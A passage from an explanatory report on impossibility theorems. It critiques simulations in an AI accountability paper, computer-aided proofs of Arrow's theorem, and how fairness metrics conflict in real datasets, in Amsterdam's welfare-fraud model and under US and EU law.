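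It would be easy to misread these figures as estimates of how many real AI deployments are impossible to govern. But nobody measured a deployment, and a different distribution would give different percentages. Take a group with two AI agents, both in mixed cycles, whose smallest cycle has two members, so the threshold is 0.5:

| How the program draws autonomy | Chance that one agent's compound autonomy exceeds 0.5 | Chance that both agents' do |
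|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 1), favouring high values | 86% | 74% |
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 15% | 2.4% |

The theorem is the same in both rows, but changing one line of code lowers the share of "ungovernable" groups from about three quarters to about one in forty.

The published percentages are also hard to reproduce from the paper's description. Each of these groups has six possible pairs of a person and an AI agent. At the stated density of 50%, the members of a pair influence each other a quarter of the time, so about 82% of groups should contain a two-member cycle. The threshold for those groups is 0.5 at every minimum share the experiment tried. At least 82% × 74%, or about 61%, of all groups should therefore be above the threshold, far more than the published 6.9% or 27.2%.

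In the main experiment, the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. At a density of 50%, nearly every group has a two-member cycle and all five AI agents belong to some mixed cycle. A group exceeds the threshold only if all five have a compound autonomy above 0.5, which should happen in about one group in 10,000. A batch of 1,000 would usually contain no such group, yet the paper reports an average deficit of 0.19 among the groups above the threshold. Either the program doesn't do what the paper describes or some of the figures are wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga have published their code, so someone could check which is true.

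None of this counts against the theorem, but it shows a modest use for simulation. Comparing a program's output with a rough estimate of what it should produce is a good way to catch coding errors.

### Design a test that could fail

A better experiment would calculate what each member can foresee instead of assuming the cap of 1 − Λ. For each synthetic group, the program would:

1. Draw a complete causal model, including who influences whom, what each member privately knows, how they choose, and how their choices affect the outcome.
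2. Calculate compound autonomy from that model, using the paper's definitions, and note which side of the threshold the group is on.
3. Change each member's action in turn to find out who can affect the probability of each type of outcome.
4. For each of those members, calculate the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
5. Add up these probabilities. If the total is at least 1 for every type of outcome, some rule can satisfy Attributability, the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness. If any total is below 1, no rule can.

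The theorem predicts that every group above the threshold has at least one total below 1, and Corollary 5 that no group below the threshold does. The program calculates the totals without using the threshold, so either prediction could be wrong.

We can work out the results by hand for one simple family of groups. Suppose three members form a cycle, each has only a tiny influence on the outcome, and none knows anything that helps predict it. The outcome is either harm, with probability *P*, or no harm. As we have seen, the shares of three such members can cover the harm only if *P* is at least one third. They can cover the other outcome only if *P* is at most two thirds. So if the program draws *P* evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the groups have an acceptable rule at every level of autonomy.

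The groups above the threshold that have an acceptable rule are counterexamples to the theorem, and the groups below it that lack one are counterexamples to Corollary 5. Checking a few dozen groups on each side would almost certainly have revealed both mistakes.

The proportions of one third and two thirds are as artificial as 6.9%, because they depend on how we draw *P*. But one valid counterexample refutes a general claim, however we found it. A search that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence, particularly if the sampler rarely produces the kind of group where the proof might fail.

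Simulation can also explore cases that a theorem excludes. The accountability theorem assumes that the feedback in every cycle dies down, so that the group settles into one stable pattern. Suppose each of three traders passes on 80% of any change in the previous trader's position. A change of 100 comes back as about 51 after one trip around the cycle and 26 after two. If each trader instead passes on 110%, it comes back as 133 and keeps growing. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude groups of the second kind from the framework. A financial regulator may worry most about these groups, and a simulation could show how fast losses grow and how early anyone could foresee them.

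### How often majorities form cycles

Simulation is also useful when a theorem, such as Arrow's, proves that a conflict can occur but not how often. Majority voting fails Arrow's conditions because majorities sometimes form a cycle, and whether that matters in practice depends partly on how often it happens. According to *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), researchers study how often cycles occur both in historical data and in theory, under various assumptions about voters.

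Voting theorists usually assume that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. They call this "impartial culture". With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings without ties, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the figure rises towards 8.8%. These figures aren't obvious in advance, and anyone can check them in seconds by simulating elections.

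But the 8.8% figure is for random rankings, and real voters don't rank candidates at random. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting method, checked real contests for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. There was one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls.

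*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) also found large differences between types of contest. Its data include sports results and city rankings, which it treats as elections. Overall, 86% of the contests had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the city rankings did.

A contest without a Condorcet winner doesn't necessarily contain a cycle, because two options may tie. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city lost to no other but tied with at least one. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city. These rankings must contain a cycle, because if we start with any city and keep moving to one that beats it, we eventually return to a city we have already visited. The corresponding figure for the whole collection is 6%. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, there may be a cycle among the other options, which matters to anyone who needs a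 complete ranking.

Many of these contests have more than three options, and random rankings produce more cycles as the number of options grows, so these rates can't be compared directly with 8.8%. For the American and Scottish elections, this makes the contrast with random voting even greater. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a result that impartial culture maximises the probability of majority cycles. That can't be true of every population, since a population split equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox always produces a cycle. But it does suggest treating the figure for random voting as a pessimistic benchmark rather than a forecast.

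A developer who asks people to rank chatbot answers can't tell from these figures whether the results will look more like the rankings in a Scottish council election or people's rankings of their favourite cities, so the developer has to collect the rankings and tally them.

### Prove a theorem by checking every small case

A random sample can miss an exception, but a computer can sometimes check every case, and a complete check is a proof. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, proved Arrow's theorem this way for strict rankings.

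They began with ordinary mathematics. Suppose some rule for a large number of voters and options satisfied Weak Pareto, Independence and Nondictatorship. Tang and Lin showed how to turn it into a rule for a smaller case:

- **To remove an option,** put it at the bottom of everyone's ranking, apply the original rule, and delete the option from the result.
- **To remove a voter,** have that voter copy someone else's ranking, and apply the original rule.

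The new rule still satisfies Weak Pareto and Independence. It was harder to prove that we can always choose the option or the voter so that no dictator appears. Repeating these steps eventually leads to two voters and three options, so if no acceptable rule exists for that case, none exists for any larger one.

The computer handled the small case, in which two voters with six possible rankings each can produce 36 combinations. A rule assigns one of six results to each combination, so there are 6^36 possible rules, or about 10^28, which is too many to list. But a program can build a rule one combination at a time and backtrack as soon as the rule breaks a requirement. In less than a second, the program found the only two rules that satisfy both Weak Pareto and Independence, and each makes a different voter the dictator.

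Tang and Lin confirmed this by a separate method. They translated the requirements into 106,354 logical clauses and used a SAT solver to show that no combination of true and false values satisfies them all. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether such a combination exists.

Unlike the accountability experiments, this search could have failed, because the program would have found a third rule, one without a dictator, if it existed. When Tang and Lin dropped Weak Pareto, they also discovered that only 94 of the 10^28 rules satisfy Independence. Two of these follow one voter's ranking, two reverse one voter's ranking, and each of the other 90 produces at most two different results, whatever the voters want. On Endriss and Schmidtlein's measure, Independence is therefore an extremely strong axiom on its own. Tang and Lin concluded that it causes most of the conflict, and then proved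 a more general theorem about it.

The mathematical steps were essential. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes an attempt to have another kind of program prove Arrow's theorem automatically, which succeeded only in minimal cases. With the right reduction to a small case, the method can also produce new results. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) uses it to search systematically for new theorems about ranking sets of objects. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) proves a theorem about randomised voting rules that people would probably not have found without a computer.

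*Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a review of this work, notes that some conventional proofs offer more insight than the computational ones. The complaint is fair when a solver returns only "unsatisfiable", because a policymaker needs to know which requirement to question. In this case, the list of 94 rules addresses the complaint quite well.

### What a proof checker verifies

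Unlike a simulation, a proof checker such as Lean, Isabelle or Mizar checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. Someone first has to write the definitions, assumptions and proof in a formal language.

This is worth doing even for famous theorems. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) describes how Blau found minor mistakes in Arrow's original proof, which led Arrow to adjust the theorem's conditions. Much later, John Geanakoplos published short proofs that computer scientists often used to test proof checkers. Tobias Nipkow, who used Isabelle, and Freek Wiedijk, who used Mizar, discussed missing cases and ambiguous statements in these proofs. The theorem still holds, but readers had overlooked gaps that must be filled before a proof can pass a checker.

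If someone entered the accountability theorem into Lean, the program would reject the proof of Lemma 1, which wrongly infers a low probability from little information. That check would have been far more useful than simulating 3,000 random groups. But an author could also enter Lemma 1 as an assumption. Lean would then accept the remaining algebra, and the author could truthfully report that a computer had verified the proof from its assumptions. Anyone who relies on a machine-checked theorem therefore still has to read its assumptions and definitions.

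The definitions need particular attention because a proof checker such as Lean accepts any that are well formed. It would accept a definition of foreseeability as the probability of the outcome, even though this limits the surgeon's responsibility to 10%. It also cannot check the application premises.

Similarly, a SAT solver's result can be correct for the clauses it was given even if those clauses don't match the original requirements. Lean can also help verify the translation from requirements to clauses, and *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) cites work by Cayden Codel on using it this way. A person still has to decide whether the requirements were the right ones.

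### Can a simulation teach us about the world?

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation is more like an argument or more like an experiment. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that simulations that use random numbers are more like arguments. One of their examples estimates the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 by drawing 10,000 of them at random, adding those up and multiplying by 100. The result is probably within 1.15% of the right answer.

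The simulation's result follows from what we assumed at the start. The random draws make it look like an experiment, but we learn nothing about the device that produced them, and any other source of suitable random numbers would do as well. Beisbart and Norton accept that the result can still be new to us, since people rarely see all the consequences of their assumptions.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* replies that simulations respect the logic of arguments but that researchers use and learn from them differently. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly perform on something other than the real object.

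Engineers often distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations represent the world well enough for the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg emphasises how much practical judgement goes into a simulation and doubts that the two checks can be separated so neatly. Modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, then adjust the equations and the method of calculation together until the results are good enough.

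This disagreement matters for weather models, which contain many approximations and which forecasters can compare with the weather every day, but it makes little difference to the accountability experiments. If Beisbart and Norton are right, the program can't reveal anything about real hospitals or trading firms because nobody put any information about them into it. Winsberg's account gives no reason to think it can, since the formulas need no approximation and nobody has adjusted them to fit a real group. The paper calls this computational validation of its predictions, but in the engineers' terms it is verification, and only of the last few lines of the proof.

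Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating autonomy from the records of working multi-agent systems as a next step, which would be more informative. They calculate that errors of up to 0.05 in each component of autonomy could produce an error of up to 0.1 in compound autonomy. Their invented trading firm has a compound autonomy of 0.621 and a threshold of 0.667, so a measurement that accurate would not show which side of the threshold the firm was on. Researchers would also need data on what the firm's traders could actually predict, because the threshold depends on a lemma that doesn't hold.

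## Measure the conflict in real data

The fairness theorems apply to a tool whenever base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. Nearly every tool that scores people meets both conditions, so confirming them doesn't tell a regulator much. The size of the conflict matters more, and measuring it requires data on the people the tool scores.

### What to count, and for whom

For each group, an analyst needs four counts: correct and wrong positive predictions, and correct and wrong negative ones. These give the base rate, the PPV and both error rates. If two groups have equal PPVs and FNRs, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of their odds of the outcome, which can be calculated from the base rates. Base rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of 1.5. Base rates of 15% and 5% are also ten points apart, but their ratio is about 3.4, so the gap in points can understate the conflict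 when the outcome is rare.

Each figure also needs a margin of error. Groups A and B had 300 people each and base rates of 50% and 40%. If they are random samples, the 95% range for the true gap in base rates runs from about 2 to 18 points. The tool with 10% error rates had PPVs of 90% and 85.7%, and the range for the PPV gap runs from about −3.5 to 12 points. An auditor with these samples can't tell whether the tool meets a five-point tolerance. If the measured PPV gap stayed at 4.3 points, the auditor would need about 36,000 people in each group to bring the whole range below five.

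The choice of groups can matter as much as the sample size. Suppose one employer interviews 60% of male and 40% of female applicants, another does the reverse, and all four groups are the same size. An audit that pools the two employers will show a 50% interview rate for both sexes. Stanford researchers who studied real hiring data told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they found a great deal of bias in a system whose vendor had published aggregated audits showing no measurable bias. They also think the guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to pool data this way (Fortune, 2026).

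Splitting the data more finely leaves fewer people in each group, which makes comparisons less precise. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no significant difference between men and women overall, but the 285 non-binary candidates were shortlisted at only 0.295 times the rate of men. If the agency shortlisted 10% of men, that ratio would represent about eight non-binary people, and a few different decisions would change it a lot. The disparity is still worth investigating, but the ratio isn't precise enough to compare with a legal limit.

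### Searching for fair lists in five datasets

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) built on earlier work on approximate fairness by asking how often a tool could come close to meeting all three of Chouldechova's axioms. Before using any data, they had a program go through whole-number percentages for the PPV, FNR and FPR of two groups and count the combinations that fit the identity and kept all three gaps within a tolerance.

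| Tolerance | Base rates 50% and 50% | 50% and 40% | 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 1,538 | 106 | 12 |
| 5 points | 4,696 | 1,116 | 257 |
| 10 points | 13,500 | 8,264 | 2,269 |

With a five-point tolerance, there are 1,116 possibilities when base rates differ by 10 points and 257 when they differ by 20. The exact theorem allows none in either case. Bell and colleagues conclude that fair models are "abundant rather than rare".

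When base rates are equal and the tolerance is zero, the program counts 305 possibilities at a base rate of 30% and 574 at 50%. The count should be the same at every base rate, because any pair of error rates is acceptable. It varies because the program keeps only combinations in which every rate is a whole percentage. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers depend on the grid, but they also report that possibilities are densest near 50%, and some of that pattern must come from rounding.

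The counts also include 224 combinations, out of 1,116, with a PPV below 25% in both groups, which is worse than picking people at random. Another 266 have a PPV of at least 75% in both groups. That is still a lot of useful tools, but the word "abundant" fits the full set better than it fits these 266.

Bell and colleagues also replaced PPV with accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. If the base rates are *g* apart and each gap may be at most *t*, their formula for the share of all pairs of error rates that remain possible is

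4*t*/*g* − 4*t*²/*g*².

For a five-point tolerance, this gives 100% at a base-rate gap of 10 points and 75% at a gap of 20. Equal accuracy is much easier to achieve than equal PPV, because a tool whose FPR equals its FNR is equally accurate for both groups whatever their base rates.

The second part of the study used five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and an American household survey. Bell and colleagues combined the 16 outcomes in these datasets with attributes such as sex and race to make 32 test cases. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites the study as covering 18 datasets, but the study reports five. In each case, an optimisation program looked for a list of people to flag in which at most 70% of the flags were correct and each group's PPV, FPR and FNR were between 0.8 and 1.2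 times those of a reference group. Because the test used ratios, its results don't show what a five-point tolerance would allow.

The program found an acceptable list in 29 of the 32 cases, and in 15 of those it found one at every length it tried. But it knew everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to flag, which no real tool does. A failed search is therefore strong evidence against a tool with that precision, while a successful one shows only that such a tool is mathematically possible. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce such a list.

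Their results follow the odds ratio between the groups' base rates more closely than the gap in percentage points. In the American data on travel time to work, the base rates are up to 20.6 points apart, with an odds ratio of 2.4, and acceptable lists exist for up to 55% of the people. In Ukraine's German exam, the base rates of rural and urban students are 18.4 points apart, but the odds ratio is 3.9 and there is no acceptable list. The program found an acceptable list of at least one length in all 28 cases with a ratio below 2.5, and found none in three of the four cases above 2.5.

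The fourth case is the diabetes data, where the base rate is 90% for women and 45% for men, an odds ratio of about 11. The program still found lists covering 5% to 10% of patients. Suppose a list covers 5% of the patients and 70% of its flags are correct. If the PPV and FPR are the same for both sexes, the list finds about 11% of the men with diabetes and 1% of the women. The miss rates (FNR) are then 89% and 99%, so their ratio is 1.11 and the list passes. It would fail a test that compared the shares found instead. Bell and colleagues suggest that limited resources can make fair models easier to find, but part of the reason is that a short list misses nearly everyone with diabetes, so the FNR test rules out very little.

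### Applying a correction in eight settings

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted trained models using one standard correction, which chooses separate cutoffs for each group, in eight settings including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two settings use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources.

Narla tested 21 combinations of model and setting. When the groups' selection rates started more than 20 points apart, a correction for statistical parity narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When they started less than five points apart, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. Even in the worst case, though, the gap grew only from 0.9 to 3.1 points, which would still pass a five-point test.

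Most of the failures among the larger gaps came from tiny groups. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the correction seemed to widen the gap from 55 to 71 points, but with groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the gap narrowed from 39 to 19. With those groups excluded, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases, and it worked in the last one once Narla chose the cutoffs on data the model hadn't trained on. Excluding small groups makes the figures steadier, but the audit then doesn't cover the people in them.

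A small gap between groups can also hide a large change in how everyone is treated. In data from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers default. Narla notes that the correction also changed what the model was optimising, so fairness may not account for the whole increase.

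Narla scored each correction on the criterion it targeted, either statistical parity or equal error rates, and did not measure positive predictive value (PPV). The study is therefore good evidence about how reliably a developer can meet one criterion, but it doesn't show how often a trained model can come close to meeting all three of Chouldechova's criteria.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

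All these measurements depend on an accurate record of outcomes, and errors in that record distort more than the base rates. In the earlier example, 60% of people in each group reoffended, but the police caught five sixths of the reoffenders in group A and two thirds in group B. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend and 20% of those who don't, and its flags don't affect whom the police catch.

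| | Actual reoffending, both groups | Rearrest, group A | Rearrest, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 71% | 57% |

The tool makes the same errors about both groups, but an auditor who uses arrest records will find a 14-point gap in PPV and an 8-point gap in false positive rates. These gaps make the tool look too harsh on group B, but they arise because the police catch fewer of that group's reoffenders. A developer who adjusted the tool to remove them would create a real disparity.

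The analyst usually doesn't know how many offences go unrecorded, but can work out how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the recorded base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B, and there are no wrongful arrests. The true reoffending rates could still be equal if the police catch reoffenders in group A 1.25 times as often as in group B. Surveys in which people report their own offences might show whether a difference that large is plausible.

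Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, developed a general version of this check. The analyst draws a diagram of how an error enters the data, sets a limit on its size, and computes the range of values that a fairness measure could then have. They looked for three problems in 14 widely used datasets:

- **An imperfect stand-in for the outcome**, such as performance reviews in place of the quality of someone's work.
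- **Missing outcomes**, as when a bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to.
- **The organisation's own influence on the outcome**, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and so makes them likelier to default.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Even small errors could make the range too wide to be informative. Statistical parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. This is plausible because, as the table above shows, mistakes in the arrest records don't affect whom the tool flags but do change how many of the flags seem correct. Robustness isn't a reason to think statistical parity is the right requirement.

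### Matching the criterion to the error

Knowing how the data went wrong can also help in choosing a criterion. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe that directly, but Anthis and Veitch prove that under certain assumptions it is equivalent to a criterion that we can measure:

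| How the data went wrong | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership affects how the outcome is recorded | Police record more of one group's crimes | Statistical parity |
| The outcome and group membership affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people are likelier to have lab tests | Equal error rates |
| The predictors and group membership affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose it, partly because of their finances | Calibration |

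If an analyst can establish which row applies, the conflict between the criteria is less troubling, because there is a reason to prefer one of them. In the rearrest example, the preferred criterion would be statistical parity, which the tool satisfies.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The main one is that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", so changing someone's group would not change their outcome. In the recidivism example, race affects whether a crime is recorded but not whether someone commits one. If discrimination has also made one group poorer, and poverty leads to some crimes, the equivalence can fail. Anthis and Veitch also admit it is unclear what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been white, since this could involve different parents, schools and neighbourhoods. Each row also describes only one source of error, but Fawkes and colleagues found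 that most datasets have several problems at once.

Equalizing base rates in hiring data can leave the underlying error uncorrected. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used a large audit study of age discrimination, a kind of experiment that controls for other differences between applicants. They tested a common technique that resamples the training data until both groups have the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to the fairness theorems. The resulting tools reached parity by the usual measures, but still had a disparity of about 10% when measured properly.

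The usual measures had compared predictions with employers' decisions, which were themselves biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports that in some conditions, correcting the test data even reversed the direction of the measured discrimination. Resampling equalises the base rates in a dataset, but it doesn't change who applies for jobs or how employers treated earlier applicants. Sariola and colleagues did better with corrections that used the experiment to estimate how age had affected individual decisions, but few developers have that kind of data.

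### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do most of this properly. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation, in which officials can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, have a larger share of them find a real problem, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project in detail, based on the city's code and on tests the city ran for the reporters.

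The model used 15 facts about each application, none of them gender or nationality, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The first two columns of figures below describe the original model. We calculated the false negative rates and the last column from the published figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, with some flags dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% | 41.1% |
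| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 54.1% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It decided against equalising the share of flags that are wrong because it considered that measure too focused on the model's efficiency.

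Investigators tested the model by rechecking applications from 2021 and 2022 that it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers had shown different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

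The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applications that didn't. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

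From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the project.

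The research platform Openresearch.amsterdam gives a less negative account. It reports that in the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts of performance are hard to reconcile because the model entirely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with.

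Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. The fairness theorem answers only a small part of that question. The published figures imply that, by the city's labels, 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. No imperfect model could therefore equalise all three of PPV, FPR and FNR between these groups. The city chose to measure fairness by false positive shares. Because the base rates differ, equal shares mean unequal false positive rates, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one.

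Lighthouse Reports goes further and wrongly describes it as mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias by one definition will increase it by another. If the city had dropped a random 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, the false positive shares would have been equal, as the last column of the table shows. The gaps in the share flagged and in both error rates would have shrunk, and the gap in PPV would have stayed the same. Treating people differently by nationality might well be illegal, and the city would have missed more applications that deserved investigation. But the theorem only rules out removing all the gaps at once, so a model that starts out unequal on every measure has room to improve on several together.

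The theorem doesn't explain why the bias reversed in the pilot either, because it relates rates within one set of people, and the bias changed direction between one set of applicants and the next. It also doesn't explain the extra investigations. Those more likely happened because the city's labels marked more than half of the training examples as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low for the pilot and would have been easy to raise, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain. The labels were also unreliable, since the city admitted that staff interpreted "investigation-worthy" subjectively.

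Chance may also have contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot covered 1,000 women and 1,000 men and wrongly flagged 122 of the women and 100 of the men. The rate for women is 22% higher, but the 95% range for the true gap runs from about −0.5 to 5 percentage points, so the model might not have been biased against women. A longer pilot would have narrowed the range, but it would also have put more people through needless investigations.

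## Decide what follows for a rule or a policy

When the proof is valid, the axioms matter, the case meets the theorem's conditions, and the conflict is too large to ignore, someone still has to decide what to do. The law is a good place to start, because an institution faces a legal dilemma only if the law requires all the axioms together.

### Does any law demand all the axioms?

The four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical test in American employment law, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

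The rule covers only selection rates. Suppose 50% of the applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B would do a job well. A tool with 10% error rates recommends 50% of group A and 42% of group B. The second rate is 84% of the first, so the tool passes, although its PPVs differ between the groups. If only 30% of group B would do the job well, a tool with the same error rates recommends 34% of group B. That is 68% of group A's rate, so the tool fails. Even a perfect predictor would fail, because it would recommend 30% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 60%.

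If a tool fails the test, the guidelines require the employer to carry out a formal study to show that the tool is job-related, as Mondaq explains, but failing doesn't in itself make the tool illegal. A lawsuit under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, has three steps, none of which requires equal error rates or equal PPVs. First, the person suing shows that a practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

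The guidelines may not last. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel opinion from which that account of the three steps comes, calls the guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Courts don't have to follow such opinions from the Justice Department. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) projected a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. Title VII itself, as Congress amended it in 1991, would still cover disparate impact.

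The opinion also contains an impossibility argument. White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact lawsuit, or discard them and deny people promotion because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel calls this an "impossible situation". But in 2009 the Supreme Court settled which requirement takes priority by ruling that an employer can discard the results only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, which New Haven didn't have. In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the enforcement agencies similarly say that the Office ignores how the majority reconciled the two provisions and relies on a concurrence that no other justice joined.

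New York City's Local Law 144 requires less. Employers who use an automated hiring tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio between them. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue under Title VII.

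The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify a statistical fairness criterion or a permitted gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The delay would not add a fairness criterion.

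None of these laws requires equal PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates together, so a developer can't cite Chouldechova's theorem to argue that compliance is impossible. The theorem is more useful to people drafting the next law, who could otherwise require all three by accident.

### Give up an axiom or allow a gap

When the law leaves room to choose, there are five main options. Here is what they would mean for a court that detains people its tool labels high risk:

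| Option | Example | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Give up an axiom | Let false positive rates differ | Legislature or regulator |
| Accept a tolerance | Allow gaps of up to five points | Legislature or regulator |
| Change the scope condition | Reduce the difference in reoffending | Government, through social policy |
| Redesign the decision | Offer support instead of detention | Legislature and courts |
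| Don't deploy | Leave predictions to judges | The court or its funder |

Giving up an axiom makes most sense when breaking it wrongs nobody, as with the court that offered job training. If every axiom protects someone, setting a tolerance for violations can spread the loss among the people protected. Converting percentages into people helps in choosing that tolerance. With 10,000 harmless defendants in each group, a five-point gap in false positive rates means 500 more people from one group going to jail. If the court offered training instead, the gap would mean 500 more people taking a course they didn't need, so the two courts have no reason to use the same tolerance.

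The law can also forbid options that the mathematics allows. A court could equalise error rates by giving Black and white defendants different cutoffs, but Green notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that an explicitly higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often violate American law on disparate treatment.

Dai and Xiao argue for keeping a set of conflicting measures, because each expresses some people's idea of fairness and dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. They recommend giving each measure a tolerance and a "Metric Provenance Sheet" that explains what the measure captures, whose values it reflects and what it omits. Regulators would still have a clear standard, because they could check whether a tool stays within all the tolerances.

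They also argue that several measures capture more information about fairness than one does. This is only partly true of the quantities in Chouldechova's theorem, because anyone who knows the base rate, PPV and false negative rate can calculate the false positive rate. Publishing the false positive rate is still worthwhile, since few defendants will calculate it themselves.

They also argue that training a model on conflicting goals can make it more reliable on new data. In one study they cite, a privacy constraint reduced a medical imaging model's performance by 2% on internal test data but improved it by 5% at an outside hospital. That conflict was between privacy and accuracy, so a regulator shouldn't assume that conflicting fairness measures will have the same effect.

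Keeping every measure may only postpone the choice between them. If base rates are far apart and no available tool stays within all the tolerances, somebody has to widen at least one tolerance. A developer can calculate which combinations are achievable, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide whose complaint matters most. Green cites earlier work arguing that choosing a fairness measure is a political task that people should carry out democratically. That seems right for courts and welfare offices. For a private lender, a regulator could set the criterion, or make the lender publish and defend its choice.

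### Reduce the difference in base rates

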